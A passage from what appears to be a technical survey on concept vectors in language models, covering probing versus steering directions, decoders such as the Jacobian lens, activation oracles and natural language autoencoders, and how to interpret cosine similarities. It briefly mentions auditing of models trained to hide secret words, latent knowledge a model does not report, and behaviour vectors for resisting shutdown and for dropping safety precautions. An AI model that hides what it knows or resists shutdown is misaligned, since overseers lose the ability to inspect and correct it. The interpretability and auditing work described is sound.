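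where $I$ is the identity matrix. The extra term is necessary because they had fewer training texts than activation entries, so the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Adding $\lambda I$ acts like adding the same amount of variance in every direction. When $\lambda$ is very large, the differences between directions no longer matter and $w_\lambda$ approaches the difference in means. When it is small, the covariance has more influence and $w_\lambda$ moves toward the probe end.

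They measured $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry, because raw variances differ so much between models ($\tau$ is about 0.01 in Llama and several thousand in Gemma). In the two-entry example, $\tau$ is 2.125, and setting $\lambda = \tau$ gives a direction with a cosine of 0.91 to the difference in means and an AUROC of 0.86, between the values at the two ends.

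The concepts were truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. The steering effect for truthfulness was the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one, and for sentiment it was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". All directions were compared at the same side effect, a small KL divergence of 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats on 200 neutral sentences. At that level, adding the difference in means multiplied the odds of the true answer over the most likely false one by roughly 1.4 to 1.8.

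Probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, where the held-out AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept. The difference in means had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest at much larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means.

The most striking case is Gemma, where the difference-in-means vectors barely detected truthfulness (AUROC 0.60) or sentiment (0.63) but steered both. A researcher who discarded vectors with a low AUROC would have lost two that work for steering.

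A simple calculation accounts for most of the pattern. Suppose the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference in means. Then, at a fixed side effect,

$$\frac{\text{effect of } w_\lambda}{\text{effect of } v} \approx \frac{a_\lambda}{a_v}\,\cos(w_\lambda, v),$$

where $a_\lambda$ and $a_v$ are the strengths at which the two directions use up the budget. At the probe end, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which doesn't make up for the poor alignment. The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. The actual values matched less well in Gemma, where the prediction was too low throughout, probably because a large part of its difference in means neither detects nor steers.

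To check that the result did not depend on the layer, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model. They compared the directions within one standard error of the best probing result with those within one standard error of the best steering result. Their criterion was that the steering set lie further toward the difference in means, although the two sets could overlap. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the difference in means did not steer at all. Neighbouring layers of one model are far from independent, so this is weaker evidence than 59 independent results would be, but the separation is clearly not limited to one layer.

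### Sentiment and the choice of texts

The sentiment results looked different at first. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, with 99% to 111% of its effect. An intermediate direction, chosen on one half of the held-out reviews, steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in means on the other half.

Much of this came from a mismatch between the texts used for probing and steering. The probe read the first 120 words of a review, while steering began from the first 24 words and the "Overall" phrase. In a second run, Sadeghi and Becker used the steering prompts for both probing and steering. They also matched the truthfulness texts, mainly by dropping an instruction from the steering prompt. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$, near the best probe, as a percentage of the effect of the difference in means.

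| Concept | Model | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 54% |

The probe end also steered sentiment poorly with matched texts. The advantage of an intermediate direction disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The texts in this second run were shorter as well as matched, so their length may have contributed to the drop.

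Gemma's 130% for truthfulness comes mostly from a weaker baseline, since the effect of its difference in means fell from 0.56 to 0.19 without the instruction. The difference in means was still not the best steering vector in that setting. In all six combinations, the best steering directions were closer to the difference in means than the best probes were, but the exact best direction varied with the texts and the layer. At layer 20 of Qwen, an intermediate direction changed the truthfulness margin by 0.30, compared with 0.13 for the difference in means.

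The two directions differed less in their steering effect for a third concept, "unknown". Sadeghi and Becker labelled trivia questions by whether any of the model's six answers was correct, then steered toward "unknown" to make the model decline to answer. On questions where the model's wrong answers were inconsistent, the difference in means raised the share of refusals by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so only Llama showed a clear gap.

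These results cover only weak steering in three models, with side effects measured only on neutral sentences. The truthfulness directions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, but from different questions. The family consists of directions computed from a formula, so a trained logistic probe may fall outside it.

### Probe weights that do steer

A probe can predict a model's behavior well but steer it poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions from a developer and a user, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. A Fisher discriminant predicted which instruction the model would follow with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 at its best layer, against 0.81 for the difference in means. The two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.02. Steering with the discriminant toward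 the developer's side raised compliance only from 13.2% to 15.6% of the coherent answers, and it also caused refusals and repetition.

Steering with the average of four logistic probes, one for each type of conflict, raised compliance to 53.0%. No single probe came close to that. At a somewhat lower strength, the individual probes reached 11% to 26%, while their average reached 39.5%. Averaging may have cancelled each probe's corrections for noise specific to its type of conflict and kept what the conflicts had in common. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the difference in means, so we don't know whether that would have worked better than the average.

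In the comparison of five methods on 512 concepts, logistic regression also steered nearly as well as the difference in means. Regularisation may be the reason, because with classes of equal size, a very heavy penalty on the weights turns a logistic probe's direction into the difference in means. Two logistic probes for the same concept can therefore point in very different directions if the strength of the penalty differs, and many papers mention this setting only in an appendix.

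The difference in means does not always work either. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether steering can improve the accuracy of looped models, which reuse the same layers several times. Neither probe weights nor the difference in means between successful and unsuccessful answers consistently improved accuracy. The tests were small, but the failure is not surprising, because a direction can distinguish right answers from wrong ones without containing the facts the model lacks.

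### Estimating and testing the two separately

In practice, it is best to compute two vectors from the same contrast and judge each by its own task. The probe's regularisation can be chosen by AUROC on held-out texts. For the steering vector, the difference in means is the starting point, and a few intermediate values of $\lambda$ are also worth trying. These candidates can be compared by how well they steer at a fixed level of side effects, using prompts kept out of the final test. Both vectors should come from texts and token positions like those where they will be used, since a mismatch was enough to change the sentiment results.

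The probe and the steering vector can work together. In the trivia experiment, Sadeghi and Becker used the probe to choose which questions to steer and the difference in means to steer them. In Llama, this cut the share of correct answers lost to refusals from 7.5% to 2.5%, but it also reduced the gain on inconsistent errors from 44 to 29 points. In Qwen, the gain fell less, from 30 to 25 points, and Gemma lost few correct answers to refusals even without the probe. The model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer worked better than the probe as a filter in Llama, though not in Qwen, so the probe was not essential.

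If steering with a probe's weights doesn't work, the next step is to try the difference in means before concluding that the model doesn't use the concept.

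## Turning a vector into a description in words

Probing and steering test a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A decoder starts from the vector and returns words, so it can also suggest something unexpected, for instance that a "fear" vector mostly reflects darkness or first-person narration. Some decoders are a single matrix multiplication, and others are pairs of fine-tuned language models. Their typical errors depend largely on their training objective.

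### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens takes the output vocabulary matrix $W_U$, which the model itself uses only after its last layer, and applies it directly to a vector from an earlier layer:

$$z = W_U\,v.$$

The highest entries of $z$ belong to the tokens that $v$ would promote most if it reached the end of the model unchanged, and the lowest belong to the tokens it would suppress most. If $v$ is a difference in means, the suppressed tokens should relate to the opposite pole of the concept. The method needs no training and takes a fraction of a second.

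In practice, the later layers do change the vector. Suppose an early layer stores fear in the first entry of the activation, and a later layer copies it to the second entry. Suppose also that, of these two entries, $W_U$ connects only the second to words such as "afraid". Applying the logit lens to the early vector then doesn't produce those words, even though the model goes on to write about fear.

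The Jacobian lens, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, is meant to correct for this. It uses one extra matrix for each layer $\ell$,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

where $h_L$ is the final activation. Each entry of $J_\ell$ gives the change in one entry of the final activation per small change in one entry at layer $\ell$, averaged over many texts. The readout is then $z = W_U J_\ell\, v$. In the fear example, $J_\ell$ includes the copying step, so "afraid" moves up the list. If the later layers did nothing, $J_\ell$ would be the identity matrix and the two lenses would agree. Estimating $J_\ell$ takes many passes through the model, but only once per model, and public lenses exist for small models such as Qwen3-1.7B.

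An average misses cases where the later layers treat the same vector differently in different texts. Both lenses also return isolated tokens. This works for a concept with its own vocabulary, such as fear, but a habit like answering questions indirectly has no typical tokens, so at best it shows up as a list of loosely related words.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. The version in *Activation Oracles* works as follows:

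1. Record one or more activations from the model under study.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one question mark per activation as a placeholder, and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

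4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it received activations from a conversation and had to answer questions about the instructions given to the assistant. Others were yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets. In the rest, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the recorded activations.

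One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model, which used the logit lens. In another test, open models had learned made-up facts, such as a favourite food, about fictional people, and the prompt gave only a person's name. The oracles recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% before oracle training. Oracles can therefore report some information that is absent from the text, but most of their answers in both tests were wrong, and they were not trained to express doubt.

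Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blamed part of this on the training questions. Many were about details of a complicated prompt that the activations may not contain, which encourages guessing. They replaced these with questions written by another language model, which first split the target model's written reasoning in two. Each question was about the second part and was meant to be hard to answer from the first part's text but possibly answerable from its activations. They also trained the oracle on the model's own writing, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers at once, and doubled the injection strength.

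On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions gave the largest single gain. They led to more invented detail at first, since a specific claim is easier to get wrong, but later changes raised the score for avoiding invention from 68.8% to 84.6%. The score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues still describe the improvement in ability as marginal and say the main benefit is that the oracle is easier to use.

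### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody has a full list of what an activation contains. A natural language autoencoder avoids the problem by scoring a description on whether another model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model together:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of a few short paragraphs.
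2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off at the layer where $h$ came from, reads only the description and outputs an estimate $\hat h$.
3. The squared distance $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$ trains both. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of the same activation and training makes the ones with smaller errors more likely.

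The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always answering with the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, the descriptions in some runs became garbled while the FVE rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, which already gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from that starting point. The summaries are Claude's guesses at what a model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, so the descriptions inherit some of Claude's assumptions as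 well as its style.

### Texts that activate a direction

A decoder can also return an example instead of a description. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to receive a direction $v$ and write a text $x$ that activates it. The score of a text is

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos\bigl(v, h_t(x)\bigr),$$

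where $h_t(x)$ is the activation of token $t$ when the original model reads $x$ with nothing injected. The writer first learned from eight million pairs of directions and texts. Half the directions were ordinary activations, and half came from a sparse autoencoder. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for a high $s$.

This method needs no labels, and anyone with the original model can check a result by running the text through it. On 486 new activations, one generated text per activation reached an average cosine similarity of 0.76 (after subtracting the mean activation from both vectors), and the best of eight reached 0.82. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of web text averaged 0.57.

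However, the texts tend to resemble one another. When a language model described sparse-autoencoder features from these texts, its descriptions covered 38% of the real passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on real passages. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 attempts produced a text that activated the feature.

### One concept vector through several decoders

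De Schamphelaere and colleagues also gave the same concept vectors to several decoders. One vector, for "imperative phrases and calls to action", was a difference in means computed from 48 texts with the concept and 48 without. They then gave each decoder's output to a language model, which had to pick the concept from ten candidates.

| Method | Output for the "calls to action" vector | Right concept picked? |
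|---|---|---|
| Text-writing decoder | A call to action: "Discover the wave impact now! Engage with our guidance!" | Yes |
| Natural language autoencoder | Promotional copy, with "call-to-action phrases related to Dostoevsky and crypto imagery" to follow | Yes |
| Jacobian lens | Adjectives such as "captivating", "thrilling" and "insightful" | No |
| Search through web text | A passage on heroism with "Dive in and discover them now!" | Yes |
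| Steering the model with the vector | Broken slogans, such as "unlock the title of your journey!" | Yes |

The lens returned words common in advertisements, but these could not convey that the concept is a way of addressing the reader. The autoencoder's output named the concept but also included Dostoevsky and cryptocurrency, which have no obvious connection to it. The text-writing decoder produced examples of the concept without naming it, so someone still had to work out what the examples had in common.

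That last step can fail. For the concept "structured lists", all 64 generated texts were lists, but the items were political and the judge based its choice on the content. A list of words can also leave the vector's sign unclear. For a vector that points toward removing safety precautions to be more helpful, the lens returned "freedom" and "restrictions", and the judge chose the opposite attitude, support for oversight.

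The comparison did not include an activation oracle or the plain logit lens. An oracle could have answered whether the text urges the reader to do something, but only if the researcher had thought to ask. An open question, such as what the text is about, would have produced a description similar to the autoencoder's. The logit lens would have returned a list of tokens, as the Jacobian lens does.

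Each trained decoder rescales the vector before decoding it, so the description can't reflect the vector's original length. Vectors for slight fear and overwhelming fear become the same input if they point in the same direction.

The next table gives the share of vectors for which the judge picked the right concept, which would be 10% by chance. The last column covers behaviours such as narcissism and resisting shutdown, whose vectors came from a training procedure rather than a difference in means.

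| Method | 334 text concepts | 128 code concepts | 38 maths concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-writing decoder | 95.8% | 69.5% | 42.1% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 85.7% |
| Jacobian lens | 85.3% | 48.4% | 23.7% | 71.4% |
| Search through web text | 61.4% | 21.1% | 31.6% | 51.3% |
| Real texts with the concept | 99.4% | 82.8% | 50.0% | 99.2% |

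The lens does well for a method that returns only ten tokens. The trained decoders outperform it by more on code than on ordinary text, where a concept is more likely to have its own words. The low scores for mathematics are weak evidence about the decoders, because the judge recognised the concept only half the time even from real examples.

Picking from ten candidates is much easier than describing a vector from nothing, because one relevant word can be enough. But for the first three columns, the wrong candidates came from the same genre as the right one. Vectors within a genre had a median cosine of 0.73 because they shared the same texts without the concept, so the output had to convey the small differences between them. All these results come from one 27-billion-parameter model, and small models may give different results.

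### Why a difference vector is an unusual input

An activation from a real text contains a large offset common to all activations, plus information about the current token, the topic, the genre and the grammar of the unfinished sentence. Taking a difference in means cancels most of this and leaves a vector that no text would produce.

Rescaling gives the vector a normal length, but its content is still unusual. If a typical activation is ten times as long as the fear vector, the rescaled vector holds ten times the usual difference in fear, without being tied to any particular sentence or token. A verbaliser has only described activations from real texts, and its warm-up summaries always ended by describing the final token. It is therefore likely to invent a text and a final token when given a bare vector, which may explain the reference to Dostoevsky.

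The lenses don't have this problem because they are linear. Leaving aside the rescaling before the vocabulary matrix, subtracting the reading of $h$ from the reading of $h + v$ gives exactly the reading of $v$. The text-writing decoder also has an advantage, because half the directions it was trained on came from a sparse autoencoder and were not whole activations.

Trained decoders can still interpret difference vectors to some extent. The oracles in *Activation Oracles* had never seen a difference vector in training. Given the change in activations between an original and a fine-tuned model, they helped an auditing agent find the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, about as well as an earlier method that required tuning for each task. The natural language autoencoder also did well, scoring 92.8% on text concepts, but on difference vectors it was only level with the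 text-writing decoder. On whole activations it had a clear lead. When questions had an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of a country that the question only describes, the autoencoder named that step 81.5% of the time and the text-writing decoder 50.0%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this only weakly suggests that bare vectors put the autoencoder at a disadvantage.

A safer way to use a trained decoder is to add the concept vector to activations from ordinary texts and decode the result. Decoding the same activations without the vector shows which parts of the description come from the text. This method requires many more decodings, and the description has less room for the concept because it also covers the text.

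### Injected concepts and hidden knowledge in Qwen3-8B

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used this approach on a small model, Qwen3-8B, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They computed vectors for 58 concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages, and added them at layer 12 while the model read 48 web documents. They dropped one concept, xylophones, because its vector did not make the model write about xylophones. Each added vector was as long as a typical activation, so the concepts were not subtle. An autoencoder described the resulting activations, and a judge decided whether each description was noticeably about the added concept.

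The autoencoder had trained only on layer 24, yet it described the concepts more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. The injected vector probably stands out most near the layer where it enters, before later layers transform it and add their own output, so this result doesn't show where the model itself represents such concepts most clearly. Models with secret words provide some evidence that doesn't depend on injection. For six of the 20, the autoencoder also found the word more often from an early layer than from layer 24, though Bazzani and Mossing highlighted these six because they showed the pattern. A version that received layers 8 to 35 together did better on both tasks.

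They also tested latent knowledge, meaning information that a model has but does not report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. They gave it either the text itself or the autoencoder's descriptions of activations from four to eight places in the text. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text.

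This suggests that the activations contain clues the model does not use when asked directly. The verbaliser may also have contributed, because it was further trained to describe texts and might make inferences that the original model did not. A useful comparison would be a copy of Qwen3-8B with the same training in description that received the text instead of the activations.

To reduce false claims, Bazzani and Mossing continued training for 50 rounds after the usual 500. In these extra rounds, a language model checked each description against the text and several possible continuations, and gave extra reward for specific claims that were correct. The share of correct claims about the text rose substantially. The only clear drawback was that the autoencoder detected injected concepts less often.

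Applying the same kind of supervision throughout training, rather than only in a short final phase, replaced false claims with vague ones. For a notice about a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary autoencoder named the wrong universities. The one supervised throughout produced "academic event or presentation announcement" with "language or cultural participation", which is not clearly wrong but not very useful. After the short final phase, a judge's vagueness score had risen only from 3.2 to 3.6.

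Longer training improved some scores and worsened others. In 12 runs, every score rose steeply over the first 100 rounds. The autoencoders then kept getting better at recovering secret words and injected concepts for most of the remaining 400. But they became worse at identifying a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind a maths answer that the model had given without written working, even as reconstruction improved. A description has limited room, and these facts may be less useful for rebuilding an activation than the exact words at the end of the text. The training score is therefore a poor guide to when to stop if the goal is to learn about concepts.

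### Invented detail

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, measured how often decoders produce made-up information. They took Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token of each of 250 one-sentence patient summaries and asked three question-answering decoders, including an activation oracle, for the patient's name. The decoders produced a made-up name in 87% to 99% of cases and the correct name in at most 9%.

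Zhao and colleagues' own decoder first tries to rewrite the source text, and a separate model then answers questions from the rewritten text alone. The decoder invented a name in only 10% of cases but was right in only 3%, so it had mainly learned to leave names out. The extra step lets a person read the rewritten text and see where a wrong answer came from.

The same experiment shows why a baseline without any information is useful. The final version of their decoder gave the patient's sex correctly 70% of the time, the same score the answering model got with nothing to read. The three other decoders scored 99% to 100%, so they did read the sex from the activation, but they made up nearly all the names. A decoder can therefore be reliable on broad properties even when it is unreliable on details such as names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same tendency in Claude, where claims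 about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations.

An easy way to test a claim in a description is to check whether it recurs in other descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. A concept vector has no neighbouring tokens, but one can decode it many times, or decode vectors computed from separate halves of the texts, and see which claims recur. Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's accuracy on secret words from 46.6% to 94.3% by keeping an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, though only 19.4% of the cases met that threshold.

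Agreement between samples does not catch an error that the decoder makes repeatedly. For a question about a country that the text described but did not name, the correct answer was Brazil, but the text-writing decoder put Jamaica in seven of eight texts. The natural language autoencoder named Brazil in all eight descriptions of the same activation. A second decoder of a different type is therefore a better check than more samples from the first, although two decoders that started as copies of the same model may share some mistakes.

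### Guessing the source text

A decoder can also give a correct answer merely by recovering the text that produced the activation and inferring the answer from that text. Researchers call this text inversion. For example, if an oracle describes a model as suspicious of a user, it may only have inferred that the user's message was suspicious.

An autoencoder can get a high reconstruction score largely by quoting the text in its descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor to predict activations from the last 12 tokens of the text, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An autoencoder that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8, and it often copied long stretches of the text into its descriptions.

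To check whether the activations add anything, researchers can give a language model the same text without them and ask it the same question. Bazzani and Mossing cite one such comparison, in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than a language model given only the transcript at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour. Tests that use information found only in the model's weights, such as the fictional people's favourite foods, avoid this problem because the text doesn't contain the answer.

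The matching baseline for a concept vector is to show a language model the two sets of texts used to compute the vector and ask how they differ. If this baseline and the decoder of a fear vector both return "suspense stories in dark houses", the decoder has described the contrast between the texts accurately but revealed nothing about how the model under study represents fear.

### Testing a description against the model

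Good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for tests beyond the training objective. To check whether the two halves of an autoencoder shared a private code, they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also found that deleting a single true claim harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

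An autoencoder also allows a causal test. A researcher edits the description, passes the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and steers the model with the difference between the two resulting vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation partway through a rhyme. Steering changed the rhyme to match in about half the attempts. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than they were with a random vector. The second test is stronger evidence because the edited words do not appear in the answers, so the vector cannot have worked simply by promoting them.

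The same subtraction could test a concept vector directly. Subtracting the reconstructions of two descriptions that differ only in whether they call the text fearful gives a fear vector derived from words alone. If this vector's cosine similarity to the original vector is no higher than to vectors for sadness or disgust, "fear" was too specific a description of the original.

Random vectors are a necessary control because a decoder that always produces fluent text will do so even for a meaningless direction, and a reader will usually find some theme in the text. This is easy to spot with the text-writing decoder, whose texts for random directions reached an average cosine of only 0.05. For an oracle or an autoencoder, one can mix random vectors with the real ones and have a judge match the descriptions to concepts without knowing which vectors are random.

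The most direct way to check a description is to run a text that fits it through the model. If the text does not activate the vector, the description is wrong or incomplete. But the description can still be wrong if the text does activate it. In one of De Schamphelaere and colleagues' examples, the source text was about how milk from different mothers varied. The decoder wrote about bacteria in different mothers' guts, yet its text had a cosine of 0.87 with the original activation. In another, the decoder correctly named Indonesia, which the source text had only described, while the autoencoder suggested Australia or New Zealand. Both texts matched the activation about equally well, with the closest match at the word "at" near the end of the question. The word "Indonesia" had a cosine near zero, so the check could not have shown which country was right. It helps to check which token activates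 the vector, as well as how strongly.

Even a correct description can match more than one vector. When researchers optimised vectors until an oracle's output named a chosen concept, those vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with the ordinary vector for that concept.

The most practical use of a description is to improve the contrast. If descriptions of a fear vector from several decoders mention first-person narration, the researcher can write new stories in the third person for both poles, recompute the vector, and check whether the new descriptions still mention fear but no longer mention the narration.

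## Measuring the similarity of two concept vectors

Decoders can give the same description to two vectors that point in very different directions, so researchers usually compare the vectors directly, using cosine similarity. The result is hard to interpret. A cosine of 0.3 between an honesty vector and a fairness vector may mean that the two concepts are closely related, that the vectors are no closer than most pairs, or only that both vectors came from the same kind of text.

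### What counts as a high cosine

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 for a width of 4,096. Several papers use this distribution as their baseline. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* counts a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations, and *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that anything beyond 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero. By this standard, a cosine of 0.3 is very large, at 19 standard deviations from zero.

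The baseline is much too easy to beat, because concept vectors don't spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. Let $\lambda_i$ be the average squared length of a set of vectors along its $i$-th main axis. The typical (root-mean-square) cosine between two vectors from the set is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad D = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}.$$

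$D$ is an effective number of dimensions. It equals $d$ when the vectors extend equally far along every axis and falls toward 1 when a single axis dominates. Scherbakov and colleagues found a $D$ of only 10.3 for their 1,036 vectors in Qwen3-8B, which implies a typical cosine of 0.31, about twenty times the figure for random directions. The main axis accounts for 24% of the squared length. It runs roughly from bad to good, with "exploitation" near one end and "earning trust" near the other. A cosine of 0.3 between the vectors for honesty and fairness may therefore reflect only that both concepts are good.

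The average cosine in a set of vectors can be near zero even when many pairs have cosines well above or below it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes the cosines among its 500 single-word vectors in Gemma 3 27B as near zero on average, and their mean is 0.032. But their standard deviation is 0.281, about twenty times the standard deviation for random directions. If the cosines follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of the pairs have a cosine above 0.3 or below -0.3.

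A fair baseline uses vectors for unrelated concepts from the same model and layer, built with the same recipe and the same number of texts. For example, the vector for "warmth against coldness" in Qwen3-8B has a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 vectors. Its cosine is 0.943 with "empathy against indifference" and 0.850 with "care against harm". A concept with a cosine of 0.3 to warmth is therefore closer to it than most, but much less close than empathy or care.

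When each vector runs from one pole to another, the sign of the cosine between two vectors depends on the order of the poles. Changing "exploitation against mutual respect" to "mutual respect against exploitation" reverses the vector and flips the sign of its cosine with every other vector. The researcher should either order all the poles by a consistent rule or compare absolute values.

### Shared offsets and centring

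Take two unit vectors at right angles and add the same third vector to both, with a length of 2 and at right angles to each of them. The new vectors have a dot product of 4 and a squared length of 5, so their cosine is 0.8, although everything specific to each is unrelated to the other. For an offset of length $c$, the cosine is

$$\frac{c^2}{1 + c^2}.$$

Subtracting the offset, which is the purpose of centring, brings it back to 0.

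Raw activations have a large offset of this kind. As a result, they point in similar directions whatever the text is about, which researchers call anisotropy. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. Mamba's final states for ten sentences on unrelated subjects, such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had an average cosine of 0.9999, an angle of less than one degree. Averaging over tokens instead of taking the final state lowered the average cosine to 0.453.

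A difference in means cancels any offset that all activations share, but it can introduce a new one. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* computed vectors for 136 mathematical concepts in a 7-billion-parameter model by subtracting the mean activation on the same non-mathematical texts from each concept's mean. The average cosine between pairs of vectors was 0.80, because every vector contained the difference between mathematical and non-mathematical text. Using general mathematical texts as the baseline instead only lowered it to 0.73. The remaining similarity seems to have come largely from a shared style of writing. When the model was steered with these vectors at very high strength, 94% of the words it produced were connectives such as "so" and "therefore".

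Centring on the average of all the concepts brought the average cosine to zero, but it does so by construction, so this isn't evidence that centring helps. A better test uses pairs in which one structure is a special case of another, such as groups and monoids (every group is a monoid). Texts about the special case should score fairly high on the vector for the general structure (its parent) and low on vectors for unrelated structures. Before centring, these texts scored 98% as high on the parent's vector as the parent's own texts did, and 91% as high on unrelated structures' vectors as those structures' own texts did. After centring, the figures were 76% and −3%. The AUROC for telling parents from unrelated structures rose from 0.63 to 0.90.

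The set used for centring has to be large. Centring $n$ vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, gives every pair a cosine of $-1/(n-1)$. This is negligible with 136 concepts, but it is −0.25 with five emotions, and with two vectors the cosine is always −1. The set also has to be varied, because centring on a list of unpleasant emotions removes the unpleasantness that fear and disgust share.

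Centring makes less sense for vectors that run between two poles. Their average depends on which pole someone happened to name first in each pair, so it is better to leave them uncentred and rely on the baseline of unrelated pairs.

### Noise makes cosines too small

In thousands of dimensions, the sampling noise in one vector is usually almost at right angles to the noise in another. It therefore adds almost nothing to the dot product, but it makes both vectors longer, which shrinks the cosine:

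$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_1 r_2}.$$

Here $r_1$ is the cosine that the first vector would have with another vector for the same concept, computed from an equally large set of new texts, and $r_2$ is the same quantity for the second vector. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the equivalent formula for correlations. In Scherbakov and colleagues' data, vectors for the same concept had a cosine of about 0.43 when each was computed from 8 stories per pole. Two concepts with a true cosine of 0.6 would therefore have a measured cosine of 0.26. With 128 stories per pole, the measured cosine would be about 0.55.

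Dividing by the square root corrects for this, but only with the right values of $r$. The split-half agreement compares vectors from half the texts, and a vector from all of them is less noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one to the other:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2\,r_{\text{half}}}{1 + r_{\text{half}}}.$$

An agreement of 0.43 between halves corresponds to 0.60 for the full set. If the true cosine is 0.6, the full vectors will show about 0.36, and dividing by 0.60 recovers the true value. Dividing by 0.43 gives 0.84, a large overcorrection. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026), which correlates measurements of attention heads, divides by the uncorrected half-sample values and therefore describes its adjusted figure as a diagnostic rather than a calibrated estimate.

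The same arithmetic sets an upper limit on the measured cosine. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, most vectors had a split-half agreement of at least 0.91, but in two of the three models the image vectors for emotions and spatial relations had agreements of 0.45 to 0.84. Even if a text vector and an image vector represented the same direction, agreements of 0.91 and 0.45 would limit their measured cosine to about 0.77.

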